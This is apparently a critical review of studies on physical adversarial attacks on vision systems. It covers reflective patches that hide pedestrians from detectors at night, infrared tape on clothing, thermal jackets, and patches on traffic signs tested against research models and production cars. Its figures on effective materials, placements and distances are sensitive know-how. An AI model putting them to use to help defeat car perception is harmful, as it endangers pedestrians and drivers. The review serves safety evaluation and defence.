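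Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by 16.2 percentage points for RetinaNet, 15.6 for YOLOv3, 8.5 for Faster R-CNN and 8.9 for Cascade R-CNN. Chen and colleagues call this adversarial training, which usually means training on attacked images, but they describe their added images only as low-light and headlight scenes. The detectors may have learned to cope with bright patches or may just have become better at finding people in the dark. Comparing the miss rates for the same frames without patches, before and after fine-tuning, would help distinguish between these explanations.

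The highest rate in the table, 93.6%, comes from KITTI, a dataset of daytime images. Chen and colleagues say KITTI covers different times and weather conditions, but *DriveDiTFit* (2024), a paper on generating artificial driving scenes, classifies it as 100% daytime and 100% clear or cloudy. The recordings date from five days in September and October 2011. Real patches would look dull in such light, so the KITTI results measure the effect of pasting white, glowing shapes over pedestrians in daylight, not how well the attack works at night.

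All four fine-tuned detectors failed more often on KITTI's daylight images than on the night-time frames, some slightly and others considerably. This suggests that the attack works because the patches hide parts of the body. If the failures came from the contrast between a bright patch and dark clothing, the attack should be weaker in daylight, when the clothing is much brighter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two sets show different people at different sizes. Gilroy and colleagues note that KITTI pedestrians can also be hard to detect because of their distance, the lighting or objects in front of them.

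### Darkness, covering or placement

A detector might miss the people in these images because of the dark, because the patches cover too much of each person, or because the search found especially harmful positions. Chen and colleagues don't report a miss rate for the same images without patches or a test with patches in random positions. They also didn't test ordinary reflective strips.

Suppose a detector already misses a share b of the pedestrians without patches, and the patches hide a share a of the remaining ones. If every image counts, the reported success rate is

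ASR = b + (1 − b) · a.

If YOLOv3 missed 30% of the people in the original night-time frames, the attack's 36.7% success rate against it would mean that the patches hid only about 10% of the people it would otherwise have found. Under the same assumption, the patches would have hidden 76% from RetinaNet. Darkness could therefore explain most of the results for three of the detectors, but little of the result for RetinaNet unless it already performed very badly without the patches. This objection would not apply if Chen and colleagues had first removed the images in which the detector found nobody, but they don't mention doing so.

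A good explanation for RetinaNet's results is that the patches cover part of the body. They fill 13 of the box's 50 cells, or 26% of its area, not counting any glow. On a person 1.7 m tall, that is about 0.31 m², the area of five sheets of A4 paper or a reflective band 5 cm wide and 6 m long. If the body fills 60% of the box and all the patches are on it, they cover 43% of the visible body.

Gilroy and colleagues measured how well detectors find pedestrians who are partly hidden. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO, including RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on 820 pedestrians with between 0 and 99% of the body hidden. Most detectors began to miss many pedestrians once more than half the body was hidden. RetinaNet's performance began to fall when about 30% was hidden, and beyond that point it missed more people than any other model. It also had the lowest overall score for finding people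 and fitting boxes around them.

So 13 white patches might cover enough of the body to defeat RetinaNet while the other detectors still find most people, even without headlights or carefully chosen positions. The match is only suggestive, because Gilroy and colleagues used objects in front of the person, real or added to the image, whereas scattered white squares leave clothing visible between them. The squares might hinder detection less than one large obstacle, or more if they break up the body's outline.

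A smaller white area interferes with detection much less. When Cao and colleagues gave their pedestrian a blank sheet of paper instead of an adversarial patch, the detector still found the person with more than 90% confidence. Huang and colleagues' plain white patch also almost never worked under the usual overlap rule. Both white areas covered far less than a quarter of the box, so these results don't rule out covering as the cause.

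The confidence threshold may contribute to the differences between detectors. In one example from Gilroy and colleagues, Faster R-CNN found a partly hidden pedestrian with 88% confidence, while SSD, a single-stage detector, found the same person with only 22%. SSD would miss that person at a threshold of 50% but not at 20%. Chen and colleagues don't state their threshold, and a detector that tends to give low scores can look easy to attack if the threshold is high.

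In their work on thermal jackets, Zhu and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the reflective attack study. They tested an ordinary jacket, one with 36 squares in random positions and one with 36 squares in optimised positions, first in simulation and then on eight volunteers, in 6,000 images taken from 100 videos. Their detector was YOLOv9, a much newer model than any of the four that Chen and colleagues tested. The table gives its miss rates.

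| Jacket | Simulation | Real, indoors | Real, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random positions | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Optimised positions | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

In simulation, the random squares raised the miss rate by about 34 percentage points, and optimising their positions added another 48. On real people, random squares added 15 to 19 points and optimisation added about 54. So the positions of plain squares can matter a great deal, which supports Chen and colleagues' basic idea.

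However, the random squares in simulation also achieved 38%, about the same as Chen and colleagues' optimised patches achieved against three of their four detectors before fine-tuning. The 12 thermal squares on the front of the jacket measure 6 by 6 cm each and cover about 0.04 m² in total, a seventh of the area that 13 reflective patches would cover on a person 1.7 m tall. Because they cover so much more area, random reflective patches might considerably impair detection even without optimisation.

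These percentages don't carry over to reflective clothing, because the body is bright in a thermal image and the squares are dark. Zhu and colleagues also optimised their jacket on the detector they attacked and filmed from 3, 5 or 7 m, much closer than a car's braking distance. Their method of comparing the jacket with controls still applies. They found that the success rate rises with the confidence threshold, but the optimised jacket stays well ahead of the other two, so the comparison is informative even if the choice of threshold is debatable.

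*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) uses the same controls, comparing its clothing with ordinary clothing and random patterns. Tsuruoka and colleagues used randomly placed reflective patches as a control on traffic signs and found that they never succeeded in more than 24% of cases.

### More patches and different clothing

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of patches, using the detectors trained only on COCO. As the number rose, the success rate increased steadily and average recall fell. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. Average recall repeats this measurement with stricter and stricter demands on how well the box fits, from an IoU of 0.5 up to 0.95, and takes the mean:

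AR = (1/N) · Σ (pedestrians detected at IoU threshold i / actual pedestrians) × 100%,

where N is the number of thresholds. With the usual steps of 0.05, there are ten. A box with an IoU of 0.72 passes five of them, so it contributes only half as much as a perfect box, even though a car could still brake for the person inside it. A fall in average recall can therefore mean that the boxes fit less well, and not that more people have disappeared.

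Chen and colleagues report a success rate above 90% for both RetinaNet and YOLOv3 in this test, but their main table has only 36.7% for YOLOv3 with 13 patches and the same training. Both values could be correct if they used many more than 13 patches for the higher figure, but they don't state the number in the text. With 25 patches, half the box would be white, and a detector's failure to find a person under those conditions is little evidence that a few discreet patches on a jacket would fool it. There is a smaller discrepancy in the conclusion, where they give a success rate of 60% against single-stage detectors after fine-tuning. The table has 67.0% for RetinaNet and 21.1% for YOLOv3.

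Covering more of the person would produce this steady rise, but placement could also have an effect. Zhu and colleagues' success rate also rose at first, from 22% with 6 squares to 50% with 12 and 86% with 36, then fell slightly to 84% with 60. They had found earlier that a fully insulated garment has only a weak effect. Chen and colleagues don't report testing a completely white, glowing suit. If a person wearing one were easier to detect than a person with 13 patches, that would be good evidence that the arrangement matters.

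The simulation included white, blue, red, green, gray and black clothing, with 50 images of each colour and 12 patches on the upper garment. RetinaNet failed most often with black clothing and Cascade R-CNN with gray. If the cells were the same size as before, 12 patches would cover well over half of a jacket seen from the front.

Chen and colleagues suggest that pale clothing might strengthen the reflection and that dark clothing might provide more contrast. Their simulation can only address contrast, because it draws the same white patch whatever the colour of the clothing. Even so, the evidence on contrast is weak. At a success rate of 50%, a group of 50 independent images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The groups also consist of different images, and someone in black is harder to detect at night even without patches. A fairer test would change the colour of the same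 jacket in the same photographs and include a version without patches.

### White patches and real material

Chen and colleagues also describe road trials in which people would wear the reflective material at night while cars drove past. The drivers would be told in advance, and the researchers would record how the detectors performed at various distances. In the caption to their overview diagram, they write that they validated the effect in real scenes. But they report no success rate from these trials, and every rate in their paper comes from altered photographs.

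Tsuruoka and colleagues criticise this lack of physical validation. They also object to the uniform white patches, because the colour and strength of a reflection depend on the material and the light. For their work on traffic signs, they built a more realistic model in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Blender has no built-in retroreflection, so they modelled each patch as if it always faced the incoming light, which makes an ordinary mirror reflection send the light straight back.

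The researchers set the strength of the reflection from the coefficient of retroreflection (R_A) on the material's data sheet, and its colour from the spectra of the lamp and the material. They then adjusted the roughness of the simulated surface until its colour matched photographs of the real material under headlights.

The table compares patch positions optimised for uniform white reflections with positions optimised in the realistic model. It gives success rates on simulated signs for four materials, named by their type in the American standard. The smaller patches cover up to 18.75% of the sign's box, and the larger ones up to 25%.

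| Material | Smaller patch, white | Smaller patch, realistic | Larger patch, white | Larger patch, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, glass beads | 25% | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Types III and IV, micro-prisms | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Type VIII, micro-prisms | 35% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Type XI, micro-prisms | 75% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The realistic model gave the better result in seven of the eight comparisons, all except the brightest material with the larger patch. The gains were largest for the cheapest material. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per combination, so the difference between 100% and 95% could be a single trial.

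Tsuruoka and colleagues conclude that the white assumption severely underestimates what realistic materials can do. An attacker using it may choose poor positions and wrongly dismiss a cheap material as harmless. The results also suggest that the white assumption can exaggerate how well an attack works. The success rates for positions chosen with white patches differ between materials, so Tsuruoka and colleagues must have tested those positions with realistic reflections. With the dimmest material and the smaller patch, the positions worked only 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues optimised and tested their patches in white, so their success rates do not include any loss from switching to realistic materials.

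The size of the loss on a pedestrian is uncertain. A patch in the wrong shade of red or white may make little difference to a sign, but a strong reflection from a dark jacket should look white to the camera, much as Chen and colleagues assume. Their model is least reliable for dull, worn or coloured material, including patches that match coloured clothing, and at distances where the glow is the wrong size.

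Better tools for such a simulation now exist. *The Minimal Retroreflective Microfacet Model* (2026) presents a simple change to a standard computer graphics method that treats a rough surface as a collection of tiny mirrors. The change makes the surface return light towards its source, but never more light than it receives. The model's intended uses include high-visibility clothing. Researchers could use a model like this to repeat the pedestrian experiment with patches that dim and brighten as the car approaches.

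As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment or tried their patches on newer detectors. The four detectors they tested were designed between 2015 and 2018. Newer models may be better at detecting people whose bodies are covered or who are in unusual lighting. But Zhu and colleagues' results against YOLOv9 show that a newer detector can still be vulnerable to well-placed plain squares, at least when the attacker can optimise them on that detector.

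## Experiments with real reflective material

Chen and colleagues' success rates all come from altered photographs. Two other groups have tested real reflective material in front of a camera, but neither setup fully matches the pedestrian attack. Niu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, taped the material to people's clothes, but they used infrared lamps and a camera a few metres away, not a car. Tsuruoka and colleagues worked with headlights, roads and production cars, but they attacked traffic sign recognition.

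### Tape on clothes under infrared lamps

During the day, many surveillance cameras use a filter in front of the sensor to block near-infrared light, whose wavelengths are slightly too long for people to see. In the dark, they move the filter aside and light the scene with near-infrared LEDs around the lens.

Clothes lose much of their colour and texture in the resulting images. The sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally to near-infrared light, so the picture is grey. Most dyes also absorb little of this light, so a navy jacket can look as pale as a yellow one, and a printed pattern may vanish. Niu and colleagues argue that this loss makes detectors fundamentally vulnerable, because an attacker can change what little remains just by altering brightness. They brightened parts of the clothing with retroreflective tape and darkened others with black insulating tape.

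Retroreflective tape works very well with lamps around the lens. If the lamps are 5 cm from the centre of the lens, the observation angle at 5 m is about 0.6°, the same as for a car's camera 0.6 m above the headlamp at 60 m. By this measure alone, Niu and colleagues' tests at 3 to 5 m resemble a car 36 to 60 m away. But a person 5 m from a camera usually fills far more of the image than one 60 m away, which gives the detector more detail.

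The search had to choose black or white for each of 31 parts of a simulated body, which allows about 2.1 billion patterns. Niu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which treats the patterns as a breeding population. In each generation, the program takes 1,000 patterns, draws them onto a batch of 300 images and records the detector's average confidence c_i in the person for each pattern i. It turns this into a score,

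f_i = (c_max − c_i) / (c_max − c_min),

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest averages in the population. A pattern's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score:

p_i = f_i / Σ f_j.

If three patterns had average confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, they would score 0, 0.4 and 1, and their chances of being chosen as parents would be 0%, 29% and 71%. The program then swaps sections between pairs of parents and occasionally flips a part from black to white or white to black.

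The simulated people had 428 combinations of body and pose, each seen from 25 camera positions, against backgrounds from 909 real near-infrared photographs. A pattern therefore had to work from many directions to score well, unlike in Chen and colleagues' search.

Niu and colleagues attacked YOLOv5s, the same small model that Chen and colleagues used to choose their patch positions. Niu and colleagues tested the standard version and one they had fine-tuned on 13,000 near-infrared video frames of 13 people. The table gives their success rates in simulation, counting only people the detector found before the attack.

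| Simulated pattern | Standard YOLOv5s | Fine-tuned YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| All white except the head | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Random black and white | 12.9% | 79.8% |
| Optimised black and white | 56.2% | 94.1% |

The optimised pattern works much better than the random ones against the standard model. Against the fine-tuned model, almost any unusual clothing hides most people, and the optimised pattern beats the random ones by only 14 percentage points. Niu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the limited variety of near-infrared training images. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on 400 extra night-time images made the attack less successful. Extra night-time training may therefore help or harm, depending on how varied the new images are.

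Niu and colleagues then taped the pattern to real clothes and photographed moving wearers from all around. They used the standard detector.

| Distance | Ordinary clothes: missed | All white: success rate | Optimised: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 m | 1.2% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 m | 3.7% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
| Average | 1.6% | 31.5% | 87.9% |

The detector found nearly everyone in ordinary clothes, so darkness explains almost none of the missed detections. The all-white clothing is close to the fully reflective suit that Chen and colleagues didn't report testing. It hid its wearer about a third as often as the optimised pattern did, so the arrangement of the reflective material mattered a great deal, not just the amount. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of arrangement, because the optimised pattern also includes black tape and the physical test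 had no random pattern.

The published success rates are averages over all viewing angles. If the photographs were spread evenly around the wearer, the 96% success rate at 5 m suggests that the pattern worked from almost every direction. The rate was lower at 3 m, so the pattern could more easily have failed from some directions. Niu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the black tape, which no longer looks fully black close up, and to the head, hands and feet, which become easier to see.

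The real tape did better than the simulation, at 88% against 56%. But the simulation covered hundreds of bodies and poses, while the main physical comparison followed one person at short range, so the gap doesn't show that the simulation generally underestimates the tape's effect.

The most useful result for pedestrians is that real tape on a moving body can defeat a detector from many directions. It is less clear whether the tape would have the same effect under headlights. Black tape is useful in near-infrared images because ordinary clothes look pale in them, but dark clothes on an unlit road are already dark. The colour of reflective tape also matters under headlights, whereas in near-infrared images black retroreflective tape looks as bright as any other colour.

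A car's camera could in principle detect near-infrared light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack on traffic-sign recognition. With the camera at the height of the rear-view mirror, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average in almost all positions between 4 and 9 m from the sign. Common camera sensors have very similar sensitivity between 800 and 1,000 nanometres. But many colour cameras have a filter that blocks these wavelengths, and white LED headlamps emit very little light in this range. A car would need its own infrared lamps and an unfiltered camera to reproduce the conditions of the clothing test.

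### From white rectangles to measured material

Tests on traffic signs use light from headlamps, the kind relevant to night-time pedestrian detection. In *WIP*, a workshop paper from February 2024, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues divided a stop sign into a 10 × 5 grid, the same dimensions as Chen and colleagues' grid for pedestrians, and searched for the best positions for white patches. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also stuck real reflective tape on a sign in those positions and photographed it under a headlamp.

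The researchers chose the positions from a single photograph taken at 5 m, then tested them at three distances with 20 photographs each. The detector was YOLOv3-tiny, a small and fast model.

| Distance | Unaltered sign: missed | Simulated white patches: success rate | Real patches: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 m | 15% | 80% | 90% |
| 7 m | 45% | 100% | 50% |

The simulation underestimated the attack's success rate at 3 m and predicted twice the real rate at 7 m. At 7 m, the real patches caused one more failure in 20 photographs than the plain sign, so they had practically no detectable effect. The simulation also erred in both directions across viewing angles. The success rate from 30° on one side was 80% in simulation and 65% with real tape, while from 30° on the other side it was 10% in simulation and 35% with real tape.

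This is the closest available check on how Chen and colleagues simulate reflections, and it shows that no simple correction would convert their simulated success rates into real-world ones. On a person, the errors could be smaller because the patches should look whiter, or larger because a person moves.

For the full study, published in November 2025, Tsuruoka and colleagues replaced the white rectangles with the Blender model described in the previous section. They photographed four red materials under a 3,400-lumen headlamp and recorded their colours as RGB values (0 to 255). The glass-bead material measured (255, 246, 80), a bright yellow, and the strongest micro-prism material measured (255, 255, 254), almost pure white. In daylight, all four were dark red. At least with this camera, the assumption that reflections are white therefore holds only for strong reflections.

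The model treats the strength of the reflected light as nearly constant. Tsuruoka and colleagues calculate that it changes by less than 2% between 15 and 50 m, but they consider only the slant of the light and assume that the coefficient of retroreflection (R_A) stays the same. With a camera 0.6 m above the headlamp, the observation angle rises from 0.7° at 50 m to 2.3° at 15 m. On the reference curve for road signs, this would reduce R_A by a factor of about five. Simulated patches may therefore look too bright close to the car. The outdoor tests don't have this problem because they used real material.

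Tsuruoka and colleagues wanted a sign that the car would misread at night and recognise normally by day. They searched for the patch position and size that minimise

average over conditions of [C_night − α · C_day],

where C_night and C_day are the model's confidence in the correct sign by night and by day, and α sets the weight of the daytime goal. They used α = 1. A patch that leaves a confidence of 0.2 at night and 0.9 by day scores −0.7. One that leaves 0.1 and 0.5 scores only −0.4, so the search prefers the first patch even though the second is slightly more harmful at night. The program averages over random changes of lighting and camera angle. It also limits the patch's area and gives it the colour of the part of the sign underneath.

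Chen and colleagues' search has no daytime goal. For a pedestrian, the equivalent goal would be a jacket that doesn't disturb detection by day, so that testing the car in daylight wouldn't reveal the problem.

The optimised positions worked far better than random ones in most simulations. Tsuruoka and colleagues placed 100 random squares of the brightest material on the signs for each of two maximum sizes. Against a YOLOv5 model trained on American traffic signs, random squares up to the smaller size hid or changed the stop sign 13% of the time, while optimised patches did so 100% of the time. Eight of the ten combinations of sign and model gave similarly large differences.

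In the other two experiments, both with stop signs, optimisation sometimes achieved nothing. It never fooled a YOLOv5 model trained on COCO at the smaller size, but succeeded 68% of the time at the larger one. A Faster R-CNN model that could recognise only two types of sign failed in at most 5% of cases. Tsuruoka and colleagues suspect that having so few types made this model more robust. Their success rate includes misclassifications, and a model with only two labels can assign few wrong ones.

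Transfer between models was just as uneven. Stop-sign patches made for one detector succeeded 90% of the time on that detector and 55% of the time on a second, while speed-limit patches transferred perfectly. Between models trained on different sets of signs, the success rate sometimes fell to zero. Chen and colleagues' attack depends entirely on transfer, so a pedestrian test on another detector could produce almost any success rate in this range.

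### Dusk, distance and speed

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested two kinds of sign-recognition system outdoors. In one, a detector finds and names the sign in a single step. In the other, which they call two-stage, a detector finds the sign and a separate classifier reads the cropped picture. For the two-stage system, they cropped the sign themselves and tested only the classifier. A pedestrian detector is more like the single-step system, because it finds and labels a person at the same time.

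The attack on the detector succeeded more often as the light faded. With a stop sign, it worked in 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux. In these tests, 900 lux corresponded to about 20 minutes before sunset. With a 65 mph speed-limit sign, the attack worked more than 90% of the time even at 4,000 lux.

These thresholds would probably be much lower for a pedestrian. The headlamp's 3,400 lumens match the high beam of the lamp in the workshop tests, whereas low beams put only about 0.33 lux on a pedestrian's chest at 30 m. At that level, a patch with an R_A of 43 returns about 14 candela per square metre, the same luminance as a dark jacket in 900 lux of daylight. In that daylight, a patch whose ordinary colour matches the jacket would be only about twice as bright as the jacket, compared with 2,700 times on a completely dark road.

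For the driving tests, the researchers mounted a camera on the dashboard of a Toyota Yaris and drove towards each sign from 50 m away, five times at each speed. They measured the share of frames in which the research models missed or misread the sign. The table gives the results for the stop sign.

| System | Speed | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m | 35–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (YOLOv5) | 5 km/h | 61.7% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 94.7–100% |
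| Detector (YOLOv5) | 15 km/h | 73.5% | 51.4% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 99.8–100% |
| Detector (YOLOv5) | 25 km/h | 44.5% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier (SimpleCNN) | 5 km/h | 55.6% | 60.9% | 70.1% | 67.1% | 93.4–98.6% |
| Classifier (SimpleCNN) | 15 km/h | 78.2% | 75.9% | 98.3% | 100% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Classifier (SimpleCNN) | 25 km/h | 28.0% | 60.8% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 87.2–93.6% |

In their abstract, Tsuruoka and colleagues report a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 m. That figure is the lowest value beyond 35 m at 5 km/h. At 25 km/h, the classifier's failure rate drops to 87.2% in one distance band, which contradicts the paper's claim that the attack exceeded 93% at every speed.

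Closer to the sign, the failure rates are lower and erratic. At 20 to 25 m, the detector failed in 72% of frames at 5 km/h, 51% at 15 km/h and 91% at 25 km/h, with no obvious physical reason for this order. A car at 25 km/h crosses a 5 m band in 0.7 seconds, so five drives give less than four seconds of video, in which neighbouring frames look almost the same. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance or to small changes in the car's path.

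The high rates beyond 35 m may also include ordinary failures, as in the earlier stop-sign tests. The researchers don't report how often the models missed or misread an unaltered sign at each distance in these drives.

Tsuruoka and colleagues stress that 35 m is a typical braking distance at urban speeds, but cars also use frames captured closer to the sign. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if a car needs at least 15 m to stop from 30 mph, it needs only about 4 m from 25 km/h. At the speeds tested, a car could recognise the stop sign at 15 m and still stop comfortably. A faster car would have less room, but no one tested these patches at higher speeds.

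The speed-limit attack was much steadier, succeeding in at least 96% of frames at every speed and distance with a small patch of cheap glass-bead material. Tsuruoka and colleagues explain that speed-limit signs resemble one another, so a model can easily mistake one number for another. Changing one stroke of a digit can fool a sign-recognition model this way, but changing one part of a person would not turn them into another valid object.

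### Production cars and their memory

An attacker can't inspect a production car's software, which may combine many frames. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note with a Japanese 30 km/h speed-limit sign. They drove each car towards the sign 20 times at 5 km/h, starting 50 m away, and checked the display after the car had passed.

The Yaris recognised the unaltered sign in 95% of runs and the altered one in 40%. For the e-Note, recognition fell from 90% to 25%. The reported attack success rates of 60% and 75% include the cars' ordinary failures, so the patches lowered recognition by 55 and 65 percentage points. With 20 runs, the success rates have wide margins of error (roughly 39 to 78% for the Yaris and 53 to 89% for the e-Note), but both drops are far too large to be due to chance.

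This is the strongest evidence so far that reflective patches can affect a real car, but it covers only one type of sign at little more than walking pace, and the patches affected a dashboard display, not the brakes. In the published examples, the two cars made different errors, with the Yaris still showing an earlier limit of 50 km/h and the e-Note showing 60 km/h.

Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the production cars were harder to fool than the research models because they had memory across frames. If a system stores a sign it has just recognised, missing the sign in a few later frames has no effect, so the attack must prevent recognition during the car's whole approach.

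In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to four stationary production cars for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove the cars past its former position. In every run, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars seemed to store the sign's location until they had passed it.

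The same researchers tried three published sticker attacks on these cars in daylight. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, 28 never succeeded, and the other two succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Memory may explain much of the difference, although the production models may also recognise signs better.

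Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of memory by multiplying the success rates of all the occasions on which the car could recognise the sign:

S = Π (f_i)^(d / (n · v · t)).

Here d is the distance over which the car would normally see the sign, divided into n equal bands. The attack succeeds in a share f_i of the frames in band i, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the system can memorise a sign. The exponent is the time the car takes to cross one band, divided by t. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five occasions would succeed on all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

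For Tsuruoka and colleagues' drives with the stop sign and YOLOv5, the formula with t = 1 second gives an overall success rate of about 2% at 5 km/h, 13% at 15 km/h and 52% at 25 km/h, because a slower car gets more chances to recognise the sign. For the speed-limit sign at 5 km/h, it gives 100% against YOLOv5 and about 79% against the classifier. If the production cars have such a memory, an attack could plausibly still work on a speed-limit sign, but it would be wrong to expect the same from the stop-sign patches. The formula treats the occasions as independent, but real failures cluster, so unbroken failure is more likely than the formula predicts.

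Memory can also help the attacker. A car that briefly reads 30 as 60 may store the wrong number, in which case a single misreading would be enough. Wang and colleagues make the same point about fake signs. This may be why the e-Note displayed 60 km/h, but the experiment can't confirm it because nobody tested the memory of the Yaris or the e-Note.

Pedestrians would get less protection from this kind of memory. A sign stays where it is, so a car can store its position for a minute without detecting it again. A pedestrian may have stepped off the road or moved into the car's path by then, so for pedestrians the car must rely on its tracker, which drops them after a few frames or seconds without a detection. A reflective attack would therefore need to cause fewer consecutive misses to hide a pedestrian than to hide a memorised sign.

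### A camera 25 cm higher

In their static outdoor tests, Tsuruoka and colleagues first placed the camera at the headlamp's position, then moved it while keeping the lamp fixed. The table gives the success rates for the stop sign.

| Camera position | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm above the headlamp | 100% | 45% |
| 50 cm above the headlamp | 100% | 0% |
| 25 cm to the left | 96% | 0% |

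At 15 m, the distance used in most of these tests, a 25 cm movement changes the direction of view by only about 1°. The sign's shape in the picture stays almost the same, so the classifier must have responded mainly to a change in the patch's brightness or colour. On the reference curve, R_A at 1° is about 1/9 of its value at 0.2°, and at 1.9° (the angle for a camera 50 cm above the lamp) it is about 1/24. Sideways movement had a larger effect, which suggests that the patch's beam was wider in some directions than in others, as is common in micro-prism material.

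Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute their success on production cars to material that returns light towards its source whatever angle it arrives from. This sends light back to the headlamp, but the camera is elsewhere, and their own tests show that whether an attack works can depend on the camera's position. The speed-limit attack succeeded in all three camera positions against both systems, which may be why it also worked on the production cars. The researchers say that black patches on the speed-limit sign need very little light to take effect.

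In the driving tests, the classifier failed on the stop sign in 28 to 78% of frames at 15 to 20 m. A camera on the dashboard is probably about half a metre above the headlamps and also to one side of them, and the static tests suggest that the patch should have almost no effect at that offset. Some of these failures may have occurred on an unaltered sign too, or the Yaris's two headlamps may have lit the patch differently from the single test lamp. The published results don't show whether either explanation is correct.

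Changing the height of the sign weakened the attacks less. When the researchers raised it from 1.5 m to 1.75 m and 2 m, the attack on the detector always succeeded, and the attack on the classifier succeeded 76 to 100% of the time. A second car with its headlights on, behind or beside the target car, didn't prevent the attack. Each car receives mainly the reflection of its own headlights, so traffic around a pedestrian might not interfere much with reflective patches.

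A pedestrian attack could be less sensitive to the camera's position than the attack on the classifier. A patch contrasts little with a retroreflective sign face, so a small difference in how the two fade can remove the contrast. A patch on dark cloth should still stand out clearly at 15 m. The detector's steady results are consistent with this. Testing the prediction would require photographing the same patched jacket from several camera heights, including those of vans and lorries, whose cameras can be much higher above the lamps than a small car's.

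### Flat signs and moving bodies

Chen and colleagues used 13 patches, while most of the sign tests used one. To compare one patch with several, Tsuruoka and colleagues split the same total area into one to five patches and optimised each arrangement for the stop-sign classifier. The area in the table is a share of the sign's box.

| Total area | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | 5 patches |
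|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 70% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 95% | 90% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 18.75% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the total patch area was small, a single patch was much better than several at fooling the sign classifier. Once patches covered a quarter of the box, the classifier failed regardless of their number. Chen and colleagues' 13 patches also cover about a quarter of the pedestrian's box, so they fall within that range. The results don't support the idea that a few small, scattered patches would work as well.

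The advantage of one patch may not hold for people. Signs are read from the markings on their surface, so one large bright area can hide a letter or part of a digit. A pedestrian's outline probably matters more, and several patches could break it up in more places. Zhu and colleagues' thermal jacket became more effective as the number of squares rose from 6 to 36, although the total area also rose. Niu and colleagues' optimised tape pattern also worked better than the all-white clothing, which formed the largest possible connected bright area.

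A sign is also flat and rigid, and it faces the traffic, so a patch keeps the same place on it and nearly the same angle to the headlamps. One optimised position can therefore remain effective as the vehicle approaches. On a person, the patches shift with the cloth, disappear behind an arm and tilt with each step. Niu and colleagues' results show that a pattern can still work despite some of this movement and occlusion, but they designed it for the whole body and placed their lamps right beside the lens.

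A pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car usually has their side to it. Patches on the chest are then almost at right angles to the headlight beam and return hardly any light to the car. The sleeve and the outside of the leg face the headlamps, but they are narrow and often moving. An attack with patches on the front of a jacket would therefore be most plausible when the wearer faces the car, for instance when walking towards it along an unlit road.

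## Track tests of production cars with reflective clothing

Road workers wear reflective strips that wrap around their arms and legs. Part of each strip always faces the headlamps, so the strips keep reflecting light towards a car as the wearer crosses the road. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether production cars brake for pedestrians wearing strips like these. Both work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Nobody placed the strips to deceive the cars, so the tests measure an accidental effect of reflective clothing rather than an attack.

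### Three cars and four outfits

The tests used 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, all with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians (pedestrian AEB). Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk while an adult mannequin crossed in front of it from the near or far side of the road.

The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a highly reflective running jacket
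- black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

The strips formed a biological-motion configuration, which helps people recognise a moving human. Light towers added an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. Combining two directions, three light levels and four outfits gave 24 conditions, all with the car's low beams on. In two more conditions, the car used its high beams on an unlit road and the mannequin wore black.

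Kidd and Spivey scored each run by how much speed the car lost before impact:

speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began × 100%.

The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53 (2%). The institute's press release, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reductions for each combination. A reduction below 100% means that the car hit the mannequin.

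| Outfit and beams | Added road light | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams | 0 lux | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0 lux | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
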